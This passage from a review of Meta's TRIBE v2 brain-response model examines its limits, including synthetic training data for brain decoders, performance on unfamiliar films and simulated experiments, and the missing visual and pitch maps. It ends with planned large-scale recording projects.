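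A simpler possibility is that the strength of the cortical response has little to do with replaying a video. Nobody scanned people watching these 48 videos, so there is no evidence that real recordings would have done better than predicted ones.

### Synthetic responses as training data

An average response can still be useful to someone who has a little data from a particular person. In June 2026, Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues used TRIBE v2 to help train models that decode pictures from brain scans (*Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*).

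A decoder, which guesses the picture a person saw from their brain responses, normally needs thousands of pictures paired with that person's responses. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each of eight people, four from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) and four from BOLD5000. TRIBE v2 had not been trained on either dataset. For each person, they kept between 10% and 100% of the real pairs and added synthetic ones, in which TRIBE v2 predicted the response to a new photograph presented as a three-second still video. They tested the decoders only on real scans and scored them by how often the right picture was among their ten best guesses.

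The largest improvement over using the same real data alone was 68%. The next table gives the results for linear decoders.

| | NSD | BOLD5000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 7 tesla | 3 tesla |
| Pictures to choose from | 1,000 | 112 |
| Chance of success by guessing | 1% | 9% |
| Real recordings available per person | 10 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Real recordings needed to match that with synthetic data added | 7 hours | 4 hours |
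| Synthetic data alone | About chance | Slightly above chance |

The percentage gains are largest where performance is worst. Adding eight times as many synthetic responses to one hour of real NSD recordings raised the linear decoder's score by 53%, but only from about 28% to 43% of its score with all ten hours of real recordings.

The researchers tested whether the extra responses carried real information by shuffling them, so that each photograph was paired with the response to a different photograph. Correctly paired responses did better than shuffled ones in all eight people, so the gain didn't come just from having more examples. TRIBE v2 had evidently learned something about pictures that carries over to new people, even though Meta trained it on video.

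Too much synthetic data hurt decoding. Linear decoders stopped improving at around four to eight synthetic responses for every real one, and neural-network decoders often at around four. Benchetrit and colleagues analysed the linear decoders' errors and found that a moderate amount of synthetic data brought the average guess closer to the right picture, but sixteen times as much synthetic as real data made it worse again. They attribute this to the mismatch between the average response and the person's own beginning to dominate.

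The benefit also varied from person to person. Some people's decoders improved across a wide range of settings with little real data, while others improved in only a narrow range or their gains levelled off sooner. Benchetrit and colleagues expected this, because the synthetic responses are the same for everyone and suit some brains better than others. They advise choosing the amount of synthetic data separately for each dataset and decoder, using real scans held out from training.

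Four of the study's six authors also wrote the TRIBE v2 paper, yet they too count all 720 people as training participants.

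## Stimuli and tasks unlike the training recordings

TRIBE v2 was trained on fMRI recordings of people watching or listening, but its predictions also hold for some quite different experiments. It predicts the correct brain areas for faces, speech and moving dots. But it doesn't reproduce two of the most basic maps in the sensory cortex, and it has no input for what a person is trying to do.

### TRIBE v1 on unfamiliar films

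The clearest figures on unfamiliar films are for the predecessor, TRIBE v1, which was trained on *Friends* and four films. d'Ascoli and colleagues list its contest scores on a new season of *Friends* and six other films and programmes.

| Material | Average score | Lowest and highest of the four people |
|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, new season | 0.32 | 0.28–0.34 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.26 | 0.24–0.28 |
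| *Princess Mononoke* (animation) | 0.24 | 0.16–0.29 |
| *Passe-Partout* (children's television) | 0.23 | 0.16–0.28 |
| *World of Tomorrow* (animation) | 0.19 | 0.16–0.22 |
| *Planet Earth* (nature documentary) | 0.19 | 0.15–0.23 |
| A silent Charlie Chaplin film | 0.17 | 0.11–0.22 |
| Average of the six | 0.21 | 0.17–0.24 |

The average for the six is a third lower than the score for *Friends*, and the Chaplin score is slightly more than half the *Friends* score. But the model didn't always score lower on less familiar material. It did better on *Princess Mononoke* than on *Planet Earth*, even though none of its training films was animated and one was, like *Planet Earth*, a BBC nature documentary.

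Some of the drop may come from the films rather than the model. TRIBE v1 was most accurate in the areas that process sound and language, and those areas have little to respond to in a silent film. A noise ceiling for each film would help separate the two causes, but d'Ascoli and colleagues could estimate one only from *Hidden Figures* and *Life*, which the participants watched twice.

They report no scores for TRIBE v2 on these films. It might do better on Chaplin, because its training data include silent video.

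### Simulated versions of classic experiments

To see whether TRIBE v2 also works for controlled experiments, d'Ascoli and colleagues simulated tasks from Individual Brain Charting (IBC), the French project whose volunteers completed 67 tasks in the scanner. The visual simulations had four steps:

1. They gave the model pictures from several categories in random order, each as a still video lasting one second, with a new picture every eight seconds.
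2. They took the predicted typical response five seconds after each picture appeared.
3. For each category, they subtracted the average prediction for the other categories.
4. They averaged the resulting map within each of 360 areas of the cortex and correlated it with the map from the IBC volunteers.

For language, Meta's researchers gave TRIBE v2 speech and a timed transcript, then estimated the difference between conditions with the same type of statistical model as IBC. In the predicted maps, the differences appeared in regions that neuroscientists already associate with each contrast.

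| Contrast | What the predicted map showed |
|---|---|
| Faces against other pictures | Fusiform face area |
| Places against other pictures | Parahippocampal place area |
| Bodies against other pictures | Extrastriate body area |
| Written characters against other pictures | Visual word-form area |
| Speech against other sounds | Auditory association cortex and, less strongly, Broca's area |
| Emotional against physical pain, in sentences | Temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
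| Sentences against lists of words | More response on the left, and in the temporo-parietal junction |
| Complex against simple sentences | More response on the left, and in Broca's area |

d'Ascoli and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation between the predicted and measured maps for the visual tasks, and "striking qualitative agreement" for language. They plot the agreement for each contrast but don't state the correlations in the text. It's also unclear which part of the cortex they used for each region, because their list matches nine regions to only eight labels.

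The result for written characters is perhaps the most impressive visual result. Faces, bodies and places are common in the training videos, but on-screen text is much rarer, and Lahner and colleagues deliberately excluded it from their three-second clips.

The timing of the predictions is weaker evidence. d'Ascoli and colleagues note that the predicted response peaks five seconds after a picture, as a real response does. But they had shifted all the training recordings by five seconds, so most of the delay was built in.

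Meta's researchers also chose a handful of IBC's 530 contrasts without explaining why. The ones they chose are among the best-established effects in the field. A researcher planning a new experiment would learn more from seeing how well the model predicts every contrast whose stimuli it can process, including the less well-known ones.

d'Ascoli and colleagues replaced the original stimuli in several of the language simulations. They translated French sentences into English and had a speech synthesiser read them aloud. In one task, RSVP (rapid serial visual presentation), the original volunteers had read the words on a screen. Reading and listening involve different sensory areas, although subtracting one condition from another removes much of that difference. For one of the speech contrasts, the researchers couldn't download the original film, so they used clips from the *Friends* and film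 recordings instead.

### Pictures made to excite one region

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, tested the model by generating images to produce a strong predicted response in a chosen brain region. They started each image from random and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the predicted response in that region relative to the rest of the cortex. They made 3,000 adjustments per image and generated five images for each of seven regions.

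All five images for the face area contained eyes, noses or mouths. The images for the motion area, MT, looked like streaks in a long-exposure photograph, though each was a single still frame. The patterns grew larger and more organised from the first visual area, V1, to the fourth, V4, as expected. The images for the place area were only parallel lines, and Bladon and Bent don't claim that they look like places.

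Their predicted values for the face area also show a risk in relying on such images:

| Picture | Predicted response in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.02 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.04 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.08 |
| Image adjusted for the face area | 0.34 |

The adjusted image gets about four times the response of the photograph. A person's face area might not respond that strongly, because the adjustments can exploit quirks of the network as well as real preferences. Bladon and Bent tested only one photograph and one drawing, and nobody has shown the images to people in a scanner.

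### Maps of position and pitch

Responses in the early visual areas also depend on where something appears. Neighbouring locations in these areas respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field (retinotopy), and each side of the brain handles the opposite half of that field. In the primary auditory cortex, the pitch that triggers the strongest response changes gradually from one end to the other (tonotopy).

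In *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) tested whether TRIBE v2 predicts these maps. He gave the released model rotating checkerboard wedges, expanding checkerboard rings, checkerboards on one side of the screen, moving and still dots, and tones from 175 to 5,600 hertz. He then analysed the predictions as if they were real scans.

The analysis might have been too weak to detect a map even if the model had one. Strawa therefore ran it on two artificial stand-ins for the model, one with built-in maps and one without. Both had a built-in response to motion.

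| Test | TRIBE v2 | Stand-in with maps | Stand-in without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference of V1 for the opposite side (effect size) | 0.05 | 2.73 | 0.01 |
| Match with the standard map of visual angle (correlation) | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Locations that prefer the correct side | 61% | 100% | 52–57% |
| Spread of preferred pitch (octaves) | 0.14 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Change in pitch along the auditory cortex (correlation) | −0.07 | −0.99 | 0.12 |
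| Moving against still dots in the motion area (effect size) | 4.31 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

TRIBE v2 is much closer to the stand-in without maps on all five tests of position or pitch in the table. The visual result held when Strawa changed the size of the stimuli and the width of the wedges, and the auditory result held when he made all the tones equally loud.

The model did much better with motion. Of the 1% of cortical locations that responded most to movement, 22% (about 45 of 205) were in the motion area, which covers only 0.42% of the cortex. Chance would put about one there. The share fell to 10.7% when Strawa gave the model no audio instead of a silent soundtrack. The network evidently processes silence and missing audio differently, so it makes sense to test silent video both ways.

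Real visual areas also map how far things are from the centre of gaze. TRIBE v2 showed no such map with the original rings, but one appeared (correlations of 0.44 to 0.76) when Strawa changed the rings' shape or size. He thinks the model is probably responding to some overall property of the image that changes with the rings, but he doesn't know which.

The other result comes from the rotating wedge. A location that responds to the wedge's position should respond once per turn, while one that responds only to its tilt should respond twice, because the wedge has the same tilt after half a turn. In TRIBE v2's predictions, the once-per-turn response made up 74% of the power at these two rates, compared with 60% for the stand-in with maps and 48% for the one without. Strawa suggests that the visual areas may just be responding in time with the wedge, or that some coarse information about position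 remains in the model, neither of which would give a usable map.

### Why the two maps are missing

The missing map of the visual field most likely comes from Meta's design, because Meta averages the video features $f_p$ over the 256 patches of each frame:

$$\bar{f} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256} f_p$$

Suppose one feature is 1 wherever there is a checkerboard and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 0.5 whether the checkerboard fills the left or the right half of the screen. The rest of the network receives the same number in both cases, so it can't learn to tell them apart however many brain recordings it trains on. Some information about position could survive if the video model gives slightly different features to the same pattern in different places. The wedge result may reflect this, but Strawa found no usable map.

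Keeping the patches separate would remove this obstacle, but the recordings would then limit the model. The early visual areas map positions relative to where a person is looking, not positions on the screen. Only the participants in the two silent datasets had to keep their eyes on a central cross. The *Friends* viewers could look anywhere, so a model would also need data on where they were looking.

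The cause of the missing pitch map is harder to identify. Strawa names three possible causes: training sound that is mostly speech and film soundtracks, the features from the speech model, and the way the network combines those features over time. The first is a gap in the recordings, and the other two are design choices. Meta also appears to have used only the upper half of the speech model's layers, which could also contribute because the lower layers usually stay closer to the raw sound.

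An easy first test would be to run the tones through the speech model alone. More brain recordings won't help if its features barely differ between low and high tones, but if they differ clearly, the problem must be in the recordings or the rest of the network. The measurements are also coarse, since the surface TRIBE v2 uses has only about 45 locations in the primary auditory cortex.

### Predicted responses to charts

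*Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, from September 2026, tests the model on charts, which are further from films. In the original study, Walden and colleagues (2018) scanned 20 people with fMRI while they answered questions about data. Some charts showed the data as separate bubbles and others as a three-dimensional surface, like a landscape.

The replication used the original images, 60 matched pairs in colour and 60 in greyscale. The researchers turned each chart into a silent three-second video of a still frame. They subtracted the predicted response to the bubble charts from that to the surface charts, and checked whether the difference had the same direction as the original study found in its 14 reported cortical clusters.

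| Part of the brain | Clusters | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Visual areas | 8 | 7 |
| Parietal cortex | 1 | 0 |
| Frontal and cingulate areas | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 11 |

If each direction were an independent coin toss, 11 or more matches would occur about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that because neighbouring areas tend to respond together and some areas appear in both the colour and greyscale results.

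Matching direction is also a lenient standard, because even a very small predicted difference can count as a match. The predicted differences in the frontal and cingulate areas were only 0.01 to 0.02, while the largest in the visual areas was 0.14. For comparison, most of the model's predictions for an ordinary colour video with sound ranged from about −0.35 to 0.54.

The participants had to read a question, find the relevant data and choose an answer. The model received only the chart. This may explain why it predicted faint frontal activity, because frontal areas help people hold information in mind and choose a response. The researchers could have had the question read aloud, but that would simulate a person hearing it instead of reading it.

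In the original colour experiment, the left superior parietal lobule responded more to bubble charts, but TRIBE v2 predicted more response to surface charts in both colour and greyscale. This result is harder to explain by the missing question. Parietal areas help to process where things are, and a bubble chart shows its values largely through position. Meta's averaging removes most of the information about position, so it could be the cause, though nobody has tested this. If it is, the matches in visual areas would reflect the general look of the charts and not the data in them.

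### What the 25 participants' recordings leave out

Some of the model's gaps could be filled with new recordings alone. Others would also require a new kind of input.

| Missing condition | In the training recordings | What the design would need |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and actions | Almost none, apart from occasional button presses | An input for the task and the person's actions |
| Touch, smell and balance | None | An input for each sense |
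| Children and old people | None known | Output layers for new groups |
| Patients | None | Output layers for new groups |
| Languages other than English | None known | Probably nothing new |

d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They call the treatment of the brain as a passive observer a "more fundamental limitation" than the missing senses. Suppose that two people watch the same street scene, and one counts the cars while the other listens for a name. Their brains will respond differently, but TRIBE v2 receives the same video and sound for both, so its typical prediction has to be the same.

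This gap is only partly due to a lack of recordings. Courtois NeuroMod recorded people playing video games and doing memory tasks, but Meta used none of those recordings, which don't suit a model whose only inputs are pictures, sound and words.

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity also help to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. A model that leaves out the body can still be useful for predicting responses to films, but it would probably need information about the arm to predict the brain activity of someone reaching for a cup.

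The training recordings also cover a limited range of ages and no patients. The *Friends* viewers were between 31 and 47 if they match the age range of the whole project, and most of the other participants were in their twenties or early thirties. All were healthy. Meta could add output layers for children or patients without redesigning the network, but the single "unseen" layer that makes the typical prediction has no input for a person's age or whether they have had a stroke.

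### The claim about new languages

Meta's announcement says that TRIBE v2 can make zero-shot predictions for new languages, people and tasks. The paper's abstract claims only "novel stimuli, tasks and subjects", and there is little published evidence that the model works for new languages.

The only suitable test data are the recordings of *The Little Prince*, which 49 people heard in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. d'Ascoli and colleagues report that, across all 112 listeners combined, the model's predictions matched the group response better than most individuals' scans did. Most of 112 is at least 57, so this could be true if the predictions did better than the scans of all 49 English listeners and only eight of the 63 people who listened in Chinese or French.

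Meta must already have the predictions needed to score each language separately. A good score in Chinese would still need careful interpretation, because the auditory cortex responds to loudness, rhythm and pauses in any language. A better test would compare how well the full model and a version given the sound but no transcript predict activity in the language areas.

The IBC simulations were another chance to test French, but they give no evidence about other languages because d'Ascoli and colleagues used English translations.

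TRIBE v1's score of 0.23 on *Passe-Partout* may slightly support the claim. The programme is from Québec and was originally in French. If the volunteers heard it in French, the model scored slightly above its average for unfamiliar films even though the brain recordings it was trained on included no French. But d'Ascoli and colleagues don't say which language the soundtrack was in, and the training data already included recordings from all four volunteers.

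### Recording people while they do things

Two new projects with almost the same name plan to collect much more data. Meta is funding one of them, the Digital Brain Project, which aims to build the largest collection of brain recordings made with naturalistic stimuli. Nine research groups will each receive $500,000, according to the Rothschild Hospital Foundation (2026), which coordinates the project. One group will use 7-tesla fMRI to study vision (Kriegeskorte Lab, *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project*, 2026). More films and stories would broaden the training material, but they wouldn't be enough on their own for a model to learn how the brain makes decisions or controls movement.

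Stanford University launched a separate project on 2 November 2026 that focuses on tasks. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each adding another area of mental function. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention to parts of them, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The researchers will record both behaviour and brain activity. A model trained on these data could learn how the brain's response to the same scene changes with the task, if its designers include the task as an input.

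The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That total would be 31 times Meta's training total. Each person would contribute about 140 hours, twice as much as each *Friends* viewer contributed to TRIBE v2.

Only some of those hours will be fMRI. Participants will do the experiments in a 7-tesla scanner and, separately, in a helmet that measures the magnetic fields from the brain's electrical activity. The helmet can follow changes within milliseconds, which the scanner is too slow to do, but it locates activity less precisely. The Stanford team hopes a model that has to match both kinds of recording will be more detailed than either.

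The team plans to test its models on conditions left out of training and on other groups' datasets, and to compare them with simpler models. It also intends to share the data and models with other researchers. Work on brain disorders is a longer-term aim, so the first recordings may do little to fill the gap for patients. On 11 November 2026, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants, according to Chan (2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).
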